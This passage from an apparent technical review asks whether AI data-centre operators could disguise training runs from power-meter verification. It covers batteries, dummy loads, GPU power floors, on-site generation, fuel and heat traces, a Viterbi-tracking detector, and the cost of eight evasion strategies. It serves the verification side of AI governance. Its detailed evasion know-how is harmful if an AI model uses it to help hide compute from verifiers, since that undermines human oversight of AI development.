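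In their simulations, Mohammadi, Hoang and their co-authors assumed that wear costs $20 per MWh of throughput for a battery and $5 for a supercapacitor. At those rates, flattening the swing would cost about $2.4 million a year in battery wear or $0.6 million in supercapacitor wear. Meng and colleagues assumed $8 for a battery, which would bring battery wear to just under $1 million a year. These rates are assumed rather than based on measured lifetimes, but they show why designers prefer to keep the fast cycle away from the battery.

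Faster storage costs more to buy. Meng and colleagues estimated $11.1 million for the shared battery and flywheel, and $6.3 million for a battery alone with the same total power and capacity. The battery alone handled the five-minute deviations slightly better but left 43% more of the fast deviation. An operator who mainly needs to hide pauses and daily patterns would therefore have little reason to buy the flywheel. Faster storage would do more than extra megawatt-hours to hide a training cadence.

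## Dummy loads and the energy they waste

A dummy load runs only to draw power. Unlike a battery, it can raise a workload's long-run average power draw. It never fills up or runs out, so it can run for as long as the operator pays for the electricity.

### Matching at the higher level

Because a dummy load can't lower the meter reading, workloads A and B can share a profile *r* without storage only if it is at least as high as both of them at every moment:

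$$r(t)\ge\max\{d_A(t),\,d_B(t)\}.$$

In the earlier example, A alternates between 0 and 2 kW and B draws a steady 1 kW. With dummy loads, the lowest profile they can share alternates between 1 and 2 kW. Each workload then wastes 0.5 kW on average, even though both workloads average 1 kW without dummy loads. A 1 kW battery would waste almost nothing.

If both workloads also have enough storage, only the averages matter. Ignoring storage losses, the average power that A wastes is

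$$\bar w_A=\max\{\bar d_A,\,\bar d_B\}-\bar d_A.$$

The workload with the higher average wastes nothing, and the other one wastes the whole difference.

Dummy loads waste much more energy than storage when removing a fast swing in power. At the illustrative 100 MW site, filling the gaps in the one-second cycle would waste 252 MWh a day, compared with about 17 MWh for storage.

### Hiding a home behind its water heater

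A household can avoid most of this waste if the extra load does something useful. Egarter, Prokop and Elmenreich (2014), in *Load Hiding of Household's Power Demand*, simulated an electric water boiler that heats at random power levels. It could draw up to 1,600 W and had a daily energy target of 2.5 to 10 kWh.

The controller sets the boiler's power at random, drawing values between zero and the maximum from a beta distribution. It keeps the distribution's average fixed for a random period of up to an hour, then picks another. If the boiler gets more than 0.5 kWh ahead of or behind its target, the controller must pick a next average low or high enough to correct this. It doesn't need to measure the household's other appliances, whereas a battery controller has to track their power use closely.

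The researchers added this noise to two weeks of one-second readings from seven appliances in the home of a retired couple. They also tested a lead-acid battery with a version of lazy stepping. A detection program then estimated when each appliance was on. The table shows how often the program was right for five appliances and for all seven together.

| Appliance | No hiding | 1.2 kWh battery | Boiler using 10 kWh a day | Always guessing "off" |
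|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 68% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Fridge | 88% | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Coffee machine | 98% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 99% | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| Washing machine | 89% | 71% | 43% | 43% |
| Average of all seven | 91% | 74% | 75% | 75% |

The battery and the boiler had equally good results on average, but the battery did nothing to hide the coffee machine or the vacuum cleaner. Even a battery six times as large left both appliances almost fully visible. With the boiler, the program did no better on any appliance than always guessing "off". Egarter and colleagues therefore concluded that only the boiler improved privacy for individual appliances.

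That conclusion is a little too strong, since the battery did confuse the program about the fridge. The television's score of 5% is also odd, because if the score counts only whether the set is on or off, as its definition implies, an observer could reverse the program's answers and be right 95% of the time. The scores for the dishwasher and the kettle are very weak evidence, because both appliances are off so much that always guessing "off" scores at least 95%.

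The program also wasn't designed to remove the boiler's noise. This noise has a serious weakness because the boiler can only add power, so the other appliances never use more than the reading. When the boiler averages 417 W, the level needed for 10 kWh a day, about 10% of the values from its distribution are below 50 W. If the controller picks a new value every second and the other appliances hold steady, an attacker can take the lowest reading in a minute and will almost always be within 50 W of what they use. Holding each value for several minutes would make this attack much harder.

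The researchers estimated that adapting a boiler would cost less than €200 in a home that already has one, compared with €1,000–1,500 for the battery system. But their model left out water temperature, heat losses and the times when people want hot water. The best result also required 10 kWh of heating a day, so a couple who used less hot water would have to waste some of the heat or accept weaker protection.

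### Filling the gaps with computation

A computer can hide its activity in a similar way. *Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adjusts a computer's power use every 20 milliseconds. The software raises power use by running a "balloon" program that does pointless arithmetic. It can also lower power use by inserting idle time or reducing the processor's clock speed.

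Holding the power near a constant target worked badly. A classifier trained on the disguised readings could pick the running program out of eight with 67% accuracy, compared with 13% by chance. The software could respond only after a program's power had changed, so each change showed briefly in the readings. A target that varied randomly cut the classifier's accuracy to 20%.

Programs took twice as long on average with the constant target and 50% longer with the varying one. Average power was lower, so the energy needed to finish a program rose much less, by roughly 18% and 7% respectively.

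AI companies began using dummy computation to protect the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe an early fix at Meta, where engineers added a software setting, `pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1`, that generated dummy computation to smooth the power draw. PyTorch is the framework Meta's researchers use to write their models.

Starting and stopping the filler at the right moment is hard. A GPU's power drops when several pieces of computation finish, which may not be when communication starts, so Choukse and colleagues decided against triggering the filler from the communication software. Their program, Firefly, instead checks the GPU's activity about once a millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity falls below a threshold. This can bring the GPU up to its full rated power.

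Firefly then has to detect when the training job needs the chip again. The GPU's activity counters don't distinguish between programs, so Firefly periodically stops its own work to measure the activity that remains. This slowed training by less than 5%. Firefly also used many processor cores for monitoring, and because it shares a GPU context with the training job, a fault in one could crash the other.

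Meta later chose a simpler design for a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe filler that runs continuously and draws up to about 800 W per GPU. It works only on numbers held in the chip's registers, so it takes no memory from the training job. It also times its own instructions. If they slow down, the training job is probably using the same part of the chip, so the filler yields to it.

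This filler slowed applications by less than 3%, and Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses on a cluster spanning the whole site. It may still not defeat a verifier. The site's rack sensors average power over one second, which would mostly hide pulses that repeat every second even without the filler. If the result relies on those sensors, a small ripple could have survived.

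Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who raises power draw in the quiet phase towards that of the compute phase while keeping average power the same. Their detector still found every training run.

### Power floors in the chip

A power floor moves the filler into the GPU's own power controller, which can react faster than software and doesn't need to know what job is running. On the GB200, the operator can set:

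- a minimum power, as a share of the chip's rated maximum
- the fastest rate at which power may rise or fall, in watts per second
- a stop delay, which is how long the chip stays at the floor after work stops

If the job stops, the chip stays at the power floor until the stop delay ends, then reduces its power at the permitted rate. A pause shorter than the delay therefore appears only as a small dip to the floor. NVIDIA describes a similar burner for the GB300 that switches on when the chip's running average power falls to idle levels and switches off immediately if work resumes.

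Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of rated power on their production training trace, and energy use rose by 10.5%. This is the highest floor the GB200 allows, and it still left a visible swing in power. The chip can also exceed its rated power by 10% for about 50 milliseconds at a time, and the operator can't lower that limit. The GPU's power can therefore still vary by at least 20% of its rated maximum.

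For 50,000 GPUs rated at 1.2 kW each, that is 12 MW. A facility meter that averages over half a second would mostly miss the brief peaks, but it could still record a swing of up to 6 MW between the floor and the rated maximum. Firefly can fill this gap because it can reach 100% of rated power, and Choukse and colleagues suggest combining the two where a utility's limits are strict.

Floors are more economical for rare events than for every iteration. Hiding the illustrative site's five-minute pause with a battery takes 4.2 MWh of storage, which would cost at least $0.8 million at the site battery prices that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite. Burning that much energy in a dummy load costs about $500 at 12 cents per kWh, so the battery would pay for itself only after about 1,600 pauses, or more than four years at one pause a day.

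However, a chip may not tolerate burning power constantly for its whole life. The GB200 has a built-in counter for this feature because the feature's durability is limited. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but they say its actual lifespan will become clear in real training jobs.

### The cost of a gap in averages

Flattening the power draw of training and inference doesn't hide which one is running if one uses more energy than the other. In the model of Kimpson and colleagues, training averages about 90% of peak power and inference about 50%. They assumed the inference figure, but it is plausible for a site that spends most of its time generating text. A site with a 100 MW peak would average about 90 MW during training and 50 MW during inference.

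The operator can't use a dummy load to lower the power draw of training to 50 MW. It has to raise the draw of inference to 90 MW instead, which wastes 40 MW whenever it runs inference, the declared workload. That adds up to 350 GWh over a full year of inference. To hide three months of training in a year, the operator would have to waste 40 MW for the other nine months, or about 263 GWh.

At the 12 cents per kWh that Chen, Irwin and colleagues used for American homes, the full year's waste of 350 GWh would cost $42 million. A large data centre probably pays less per kWh. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that dummy workloads at gigawatt scale cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If such a site wastes a tenth of its energy, or roughly 900 GWh a year, their estimate implies a price between 2 and 11 cents per kWh. At that price, the 350 GWh would cost between $8 million and $39 million.

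The wasted electricity would be expensive, but its cost would be small compared with that of an AI data centre's hardware. Even at 12 cents per kWh, five years of waste at the illustrative 100 MW site would cost $210 million, or $4,200 for each of its 50,000 GPUs. Chips of this class cost several times that. If we assume that a GPU and its share of the server cost $40,000, the hardware would cost $2 billion, and the wasted electricity would add about 10%. Ardestani and colleagues likewise say that data-centre and accelerator expenses far exceed the utility bill.

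The operator could instead cut training power to 50 MW by switching off 44% of the chips. On the same assumptions, that would idle about $178 million worth of hardware a year, more than four times the cost of burning the electricity.

Capping the chips' power is a gentler way to lower training's power draw. In Meta's projections, cutting a GB200's power by 25%, from 1,200 to 900 W, reduces its performance by 12%. GPUs account for about 70% of a rack's power, so this cap would bring training from 90 MW down to about 74 MW. It would save up to $17 million a year in dummy load, but the lost computing would be worth $48 million at the assumed hardware price. An operator who cares mainly about money would therefore choose the dummy load.

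A shortage of grid power would change this. Meta's site uses about 1.8 kW per GPU, so 40 MW could supply another 22,000 GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues regard power as scarcer than accelerators, and say that the computing lost by leaving power unused is worth more than the electricity would cost. Dummy loads waste computing in the same way if the operator could have used their power for more chips.

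The operator also needs an explanation for the extra 40 MW. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that hidden work can only add to a site's energy use, so only an unusually high total is suspicious. A dummy load makes the total high even when no hidden work is running. Smoothing for the grid might explain an overhead of about 10%, but adding 40 MW to 50 MW is an overhead of 80%.

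### When the filler is useful work

Real work would be cheaper than a dummy load and easier to explain. When few people are using an inference site, it could use its spare capacity for jobs with no urgent deadline, such as processing a large archive of documents. Google Cloud already schedules its mix of workloads to keep utilisation continuously high.

How well this works depends on the length of the gap, which during training may be only a few tenths of a second. Choukse and colleagues note that a useful job would have to save and restore its state each time, which would delay the smoothing and slow the main job, so artificial filler suits these gaps better. Google Cloud does some of this smoothing without filler. The compiler for its own AI chips spreads the real computation more evenly around each synchronisation point, with negligible loss of performance.

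Gaps in inference demand can last for hours, long enough to run ordinary batch jobs. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) modelled GPUs that serve both inference and batch jobs. With an intermediate mix, queued batch jobs filled the capacity that inference left idle, and total power varied less. But sudden changes in inference demand still caused short, steep ramps. An operator could use batch work to close most of the 40 MW gap, and a battery or a little artificial filler to handle the ramps.

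Whether the energy is wasted depends on whether the operator would have run the batch jobs anyway, at another time or site. If so, the only loss is from delays and interruptions. If the operator runs them just to raise the meter reading, the waste is their cost minus their value. If the jobs were worth 30% of what their electricity cost, a $42 million bill would become a net loss of about $29 million. Jobs worth more than their electricity would make the disguise profitable, at least until training begins and the operator has to stop them or move them elsewhere.

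Useful filler also gives the operator another way to cheat, because the filler could be the undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues stress that different computations can produce identical power readings. If a verifier accepts 40 MW of filler as harmless, the operator could replace it with undeclared inference that has the same power profile, and the facility meter would show no change.

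## On-site generation and what the utility no longer sees

A generator behind the meter can lower a site's average reading for as long as it runs, which neither a battery nor a dummy load can do. In the earlier example, where training averages 90 MW and the declared inference workload 50 MW, an operator who generates 40 MW on site during training brings the metered average down to 50 MW. Over three months the generator supplies 88 GWh, all of which the computers use. Hiding the same three months of training with dummy loads would waste 263 GWh.

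The limit on what a battery of capacity *C* can hide over a period *T* now applies to the load minus the generation:

$$\left|\bar u-(\bar d-\bar g)\right|\le\frac{C}{T}.$$

A generator that runs steadily subtracts a constant amount from the meter reading, so the iteration cadence still shows. If the load alternates between 100 and 70 MW, 40 MW of steady generation makes the reading alternate between 60 and 30 MW. The swing is still 30 MW, but it is now more than half of the average reading instead of about a third. The operator therefore also needs fast storage to remove the swing.

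### How much a second source can hide

Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2017), in *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device*, worked out how far a renewable source can reduce the leakage rate, the average information per time step that the readings give about the load. In each step the user needs *X* units of energy, the source produces *E*, the battery already holds *B* and the meter records *Y*. The battery can store only renewable energy, and the user can't buy energy from the grid just to waste it. The reading must therefore satisfy

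$$\max\{0,\;X-B-E\}\le Y\le X.$$

A further limit applies to how much power the battery can deliver. Any energy that doesn't fit in the battery is lost.

With an unlimited battery, only the source's average output matters. The controller picks each reading at random, with probabilities that depend on the current demand, and on average uses slightly less renewable energy than the source produces. The battery then runs short only a finite number of times, which doesn't affect the long-run rate. With no battery, the controller can use only what the source is producing at that moment.

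In the simplest case, the user needs one unit with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, and the source produces one unit with probability *p*. Writing *h* for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the minimum leakage with no battery is

$$h\big(q(1-p)\big)-q\,h(p)$$

if the utility doesn't know when the source is producing, and (1 − *p*)*h*(*q*) if it does. With an unlimited battery, the minimum is

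$$p\log_2 p-q\log_2 q-(1-q+p)\log_2(1-q+p)$$

as long as *p* is no greater than *q*, and zero otherwise. The table gives the results for a user who needs a unit half the time, and who would leak 1 bit per step without the source.

| Steps in which the source produces | Unlimited battery | No battery, generation secret | No battery, generation known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
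| 25% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The leakage falls to zero once the source produces as much as the user needs, because the meter then always reads zero. With any smaller source, some information leaks in this model, because the user sometimes needs no power and can't buy any at those moments, so every purchase shows that something is on. A data centre's load rarely falls to zero, which makes it easier to hide. If the load never drops below 50 MW, the operator can buy a constant 50 MW and generate the rest.

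For batteries between the two extremes, Giaconi and colleagues simulated capacities of 1, 2, 5 and 10 units. As capacity grew, leakage quickly approached the minimum for an unlimited battery, and the battery helped most when the source produced a lot of energy. With plentiful generation, the best of the simple rules they tried was to use stored energy whenever the user needed any. Letting the rule depend on the battery's charge helped only a little. They didn't find the best possible rule for a finite battery, so a better one might leak less.

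### When the utility knows what the site generates

Without a battery, a utility that knows the source's output learns nothing in time steps when the source can cover the load, but learns the exact load in all other steps. With an unlimited battery, knowing the source's output gives the utility no advantage in the long run. The controller can spend an initial period storing energy without hiding the load. It then has enough in reserve to choose the meter readings regardless of when the source produces.

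Whether the utility can work out how much power a site generates depends on the source. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2015) point out in *Smart Meter Privacy with an Energy Harvesting Device and Instantaneous Power Constraints* that the utility could estimate solar output from the weather forecast and the panels' specifications, but might have no way of knowing what a separate microgrid supplies. It might likewise be unable to tell how much a data centre's gas plant supplies unless somebody measures the plant's fuel use.

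The theory assumes that demand and generation are each independent from one time step to the next, but solar generation is not. In the data that Giaconi and colleagues collected, rooftop panels in Texas and the UK produced nothing about half the time, mostly at night.

The result for an unlimited battery is also of little help to an operator who wants to hide the average load, because a real battery fills up. A verifier who knows both the grid purchases and the on-site generation can add them to get the average load to within *C*/*T*. The operator could make this estimate wrong by discarding some of the generated power, for example by disconnecting solar panels at noon, but would then have to get that energy elsewhere.

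### Data centres with their own power plants

Operators are building on-site generation mainly because a grid connection can take years. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports plans for 59 US data centres, totalling about 90 GW of capacity, that would generate power behind the meter. The risk-analysis firm Occam Edge counts 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would rely mainly on on-site generation.

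Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. The 90 GW figure comes from the research firm Cleanview. Its founder, Thomas, found in *Bypassing the Grid* that only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, about three quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. About 60% of the capacity had only been announced or was in early planning. By October, the announced total had passed 100 GW and operating capacity had nearly doubled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders, which suggests that developers are committed to building much of the rest.

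One of the largest projects is Stargate Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state gave the power company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines there, with a total capacity of 2,582 MW. Holbrook and colleagues put the load of the computers themselves at 1.4 GW. Cooling and other equipment also need power, and some engines must be kept in reserve, so the permitted capacity is a poor guide to the load.

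Many sites will have both a power plant and a grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generation and the right to import 1,000 MW. Its utility meter could show anything from zero to 1,000 MW while the computers do the same work. However, the grid covers any change in load that the generators don't follow, so without storage the fast swings would still show up on the meter.

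### Why the generators need batteries too

A site without a grid connection has to balance every swing in load itself. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives ramp rates of about 10–15% of capacity per minute for gas turbines and more than 100% per minute for gas engines. If a 300 MW load suddenly drops by 100 MW and stays there, a 300 MW turbine plant needs two to three minutes to follow, and an engine plant of the same size needs less than 20 seconds. If the turbines ramp at 10% per minute, a battery would have to absorb about 2.8 MWh in the meantime.

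Without a battery, surplus power when the load drops speeds up the generators, which raises the frequency of the current. Ghosh and colleagues simulated an isolated 300 MW site whose training load swung between about 200 and 300 MW. With eight turbines and no battery, the frequency rose as high as 61.5 Hz instead of the normal 60. Adding two more turbines reduced the deviations but didn't solve the problem. A 200 MVA grid-forming battery system worked well with only four turbines because it absorbed the fast swings and let the turbines adjust slowly. The simulation scaled up the load profile of a single GPU machine to the whole site, so differences between machines couldn't soften the swings.

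The same thing happened at a real site, Colossus 1. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load there jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which wore out the shafts of the turbine generators, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries. In *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, Hossain, Chaudhuri and Sinha (2026) name two causes of such wear: twisting oscillations in the shaft, and blade vibrations when the turbine runs away from its normal frequency.

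Power floors also help, but they use extra fuel. Ghosh and colleagues consider turbines alone unsuitable for AI loads unless the operator aggressively smooths the chips' power draw. In practice, suppliers add batteries. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which builds such plants, told investors that battery power averages half of gas capacity across its data-centre customers.

An off-grid site therefore has a strong reason to own the equipment needed to hide its load. The battery that protects the turbines also keeps the training cadence from showing up in their output, and so in their fuel use and exhaust.

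### A site with no utility meter

If a site has no grid connection, the utility learns nothing about its load. The energy still has to come in as fuel or sunlight, and nearly all of it leaves as heat. A verifier with access to the site could put meters on the generators' cables. A verifier outside would have to track the incoming energy or the outgoing heat, which is much slower than metering.

| Trace | What it shows | Time resolution |
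|---|---|---|
| Fuel deliveries | Average power generated | A day, from daily totals |
| Exhaust | Which generators are running, and roughly how hard | Minutes with a sensor in the stack, or single moments from the air |
| Waste heat | Total power used, including dummy loads | Minutes at best |
| Cooling equipment | The most power the site could use | Weeks or months, as construction proceeds |

Fuel use is the best substitute for a utility meter when measuring average power. Holbrook and colleagues cite a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, powering a 90 MW training run takes 18 million cubic feet a day, and powering a 50 MW inference site takes 10 million. A verifier could tell the two apart from one day's total, even if its estimate of the engines' efficiency were 10% off.

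The gas contract is less informative than the deliveries because it sets only a daily maximum. Permits are even less informative. The campus with that contract has applied to install 5,230 MW of generators, about seven times the capacity that the contracted gas could run.

An operator could also hide fuel use with a fuel store, which works like a battery placed upstream of the gas meter. Some plants keep liquefied natural gas in case the pipeline fails. Covering a 40 MW gap for 30 days would take about 240 million cubic feet of gas, or roughly 11,000 cubic metres when liquefied. That requires a large tank, but a battery covering the same gap would need to hold 28.8 GWh. As with a battery, the operator eventually has to refill the store, so deliveries match consumption over a long enough period.

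**Exhaust** can reveal a change more quickly. The low-emission burners in modern gas turbines work properly only above roughly half of full load. Holbrook and colleagues explain that emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide jump below that level, so a sensor in the stack could detect an idling turbine. A plant with many engines would probably switch some off rather than idle them all. At Stargate Frontier each engine provides about 4 MW, so a 40 MW difference would change the number of hot stacks by about ten.

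Neighbours can notice big changes without instruments. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, the site switched to diesel generators, and Axios reports that residents complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise. Neighbours could detect the change of power source this way, but they could not learn anything about what the data centre was computing.

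Aerial photographs are good for finding undeclared generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a flight over Colossus in spring 2025 that found 35 gas turbines, although the available permits covered only 15. An ordinary photograph doesn't show how much power each turbine is producing.

Emissions permits have the same weakness as fuel contracts. Amazon's planned GW Ranch campus in Texas, which will be off the grid at least initially, has a permit to emit 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from up to 7.65 GW of gas turbines, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*. If the turbines ran at full power all year, that would be about half a ton per MWh, a normal rate for gas, so the permit appears to describe maximum rather than expected use. Texas regulators have also let AI data centres start up hundreds of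 pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026).

Solar power weakens both of these traces. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes sites that get 90% of their energy from solar panels and 10% from gas. Gas deliveries would then reveal little about the load. A verifier could estimate the panels' output from their area and the weather, but a 5% error in that estimate would equal almost half the energy from gas.

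**Waste heat** doesn't depend on the fuel, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, but it lags behind the load. Suppose the illustrative 100 MW site has 1,000 cubic metres of cooling water. The 30 MW swing that repeats every second would change the water's temperature by less than 0.002°C, which is too little to detect. A five-minute pause that cuts the load by 50 MW could change it by about 3.6°C if the cooling system didn't adjust. An observer could therefore use heat to estimate the average load and detect a checkpoint or a fault, but not to find the iteration cadence or tell useful computation from a dummy load.

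**Cooling equipment** is easier to see than the heat itself. The research group Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting fans and chillers in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists reports that this gave 200–500 MW for Colossus, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The method estimates what a site could use rather than what it is using. The top of the Colossus range is also 2.5 times the bottom, while training in the example uses only 1.8 times as much power on average as inference.

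## Detecting a disguised training run at the facility meter

Fuel deliveries and waste heat change too slowly to show the timing of training iterations, but a facility meter can record it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues ask whether, with no energy storage between the computers and the meter, a passive meter on the incoming cable is enough to find a training run that the operator has declared as inference. Sensors near the chip pick up more detail (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*; Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), but a verifier is less likely to get access there.

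### The simulated site

The researchers had no recordings from a real facility, so they generated the power readings. For the training runs, they used Ko and Zhu's model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each run completes 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second, computes for 55–80% of each iteration, and draws about 30% less power while its GPUs synchronise.

One large job takes 90% of the site's peak power. Four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. The verifier has to work out whether the large job is training or inference. The small jobs run in either case, so a faint regular swing in the readings could come from them and doesn't prove that the large job is training.

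Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model. In it, decoding appears as random fluctuation spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, which grows and shrinks over several seconds as the mix of requests changes. New prompts add brief pulses at random moments. The researchers deliberately made the fluctuations large. In the frequency range the detector searches, inference fluctuates more than training. But training concentrates its fluctuation at one frequency, so its peak stands out about ten times as clearly.

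The detector first subtracts the average from the readings, so it uses only their rhythm. It doesn't use the difference in average power between training and inference, which an operator could eliminate with dummy loads or a generator.

### Why the cadence drifts

The iteration cadence appears as a line in the spectrum. Small random differences in iteration time widen this line without moving it, so a verifier can't simply look for a sharp peak. The simulated iteration times vary by about 10%, which makes a line at 1 Hz about 0.06 Hz wide.

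Lasting slowdowns do move the line, because one slow component holds up the whole run. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that such slowdowns in a production cluster tend to last for the whole job. Temporary slowdowns from overheating chips, overloaded processors and congested network links can cut throughput by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift throughput by another 1–2%.

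To imitate this, Kimpson and colleagues multiply a run's normal cadence in iteration *i* by a factor *g*ᵢ that wanders around 1:

$$g_i-1=0.98\,(g_{i-1}-1)+\epsilon_i.$$

Each iteration keeps 98% of the previous deviation and adds a small random change ε, so a slowdown persists for about 50 iterations. The researchers tried drifts with a typical size of up to 1.5 Hz. In a run at 1 Hz, a fault that cuts throughput by tens of percent shifts the cadence by only a few tenths of a hertz, so the largest drifts are much larger than ordinary faults would cause.

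### Following a moving line

The detector analyzes five minutes of readings at a time. It splits them into 36 frames, each 16 seconds long and overlapping the next by half, and computes the spectrum of each frame. Together, these spectra form a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency over time. The detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, a range it divides into 23 bins 0.0625 Hz wide.

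It then measures how far each bin stands out from the background in its own frame:

$$L_{kj}=\ln S_{kj}-\ln \tilde S_j.$$

Here *S*ₖⱼ is the strength of the oscillation in bin *k* of frame *j*, and *S̃*ⱼ is the median strength across that frame. A contrast of 0 is typical, and a contrast of 3 means the oscillation is about 20 times as strong as the median. Comparing each bin with its own frame keeps a general rise in the fluctuations from looking like a line.

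The last step is to find the path through the map, one bin per frame, that collects the most contrast. A path loses one point for every bin it moves between frames. The best path's score, averaged over the *N* = 36 frames, is

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_{k_j j}-\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right].$$

Suppose a line has a contrast of 3 and moves up by one bin per frame for three frames, while every other bin has a contrast of 0. A path that follows the line gains 9 points and loses 2 for moving, an average of 2.3 per frame. A path that stays in the first bin averages only 1. If noise produced three peaks of 1.5, each five bins from the last, a path through all of them would gain 4.5 points and lose 10, so staying in one bin would score higher. A slowly moving line therefore scores higher than scattered noise.

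The computer can find the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. For each bin in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those paths to the next frame. This method, called Viterbi tracking, comes from passive sonar, and physicists also use it to search for gravitational waves from spinning neutron stars.

Even pure noise has a best path, so the detector flags a window only if its best path scores above a threshold of about 0.91. Among simulated windows without a large training run, 1% exceed this threshold. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73.

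### Detection rates and the meter

When the operator did not try to hide the training run, the tracker detected every run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of runs with a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% with a drift of 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

The researchers also built an approximate Neyman–Pearson test, using the average spectra of both kinds of site, which a real verifier wouldn't have. It detected every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points on undisguised training.

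Each of these rates comes from 200 windows with the large training run and 200 without it. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore means two false alarms in 200 windows, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second:

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
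| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

Averaging over one second erases a swing that repeats once a second, as the formula for slow meters predicts. The specification also assumes that nothing between the load and the meter filters out the cadence, an assumption the researchers tested separately.

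A meter that takes two readings a second can't correctly measure a cadence above 1 Hz. A cadence of 1.3 Hz would appear at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker still detects it unless the meter filters out fast swings before each reading. Many instruments do this to avoid such false frequencies, and they would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

A verifier should use a faster meter anyway. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a 14.7–14.8 Hz oscillation from backup power supplies, which the utility Dominion observed in an area with many data centres. An unfiltered meter taking two readings a second would show it at 0.7–0.8 Hz, where the tracker could wrongly classify it as training. Grid operators already use faster instruments called phasor measurement units, which Cheerla says usually report 30 or 60 readings a second.

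### What disguise costs

In the harder tests, the operator knows the meter's specification and the detector's method and threshold. The operator can't tamper with the meter but controls everything behind it. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight strategies at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of them.

| Class of disguise | Most windows hidden | Cost at that setting |
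|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the timing of iterations | 24% | 159% more time to process the same data |
| Moving the cadence within the search range | None | – |
| Reshaping the swing within an iteration | None | – |
| Mixing training with other loads | None | – |
| Varying the work per iteration, costlier form | 55% | 267% more computation for the same result |
| Varying the work per iteration, stronger form | 73% | 93% more computation for the same result |

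Disguises with more overhead didn't always hide more. One timing disguise took 375% extra time but hid only 12% of windows. Fixed-frequency tests are much easier to defeat. Seven of the eight strategies hid a large share of runs from them, and one hid 88% of windows without slowing the computation.

Varying the work per iteration doesn't leave the chips idle, so the cost appears in how much the model learns from its data. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but with diminishing returns. In a standard formula, an update on a batch of *B* samples makes a fraction

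$$\frac{B}{B+B_{\text{noise}}}$$

of the greatest possible progress, where *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ depends on how much the samples disagree about which way to change the model. If *B*ₙₒᵢₛₑ is 14, two updates on batches of 14 make 0.5 each, or 1.0 in total. A single update on all 28 samples makes only 0.67.

The researchers measured this overhead by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, three times for each schedule. When they tuned the training settings for both the stronger disguise and honest training, the disguise's overhead fell from 93% to 81%. They did not tune the settings for the form with the 267% overhead, so that figure may also be higher than necessary.

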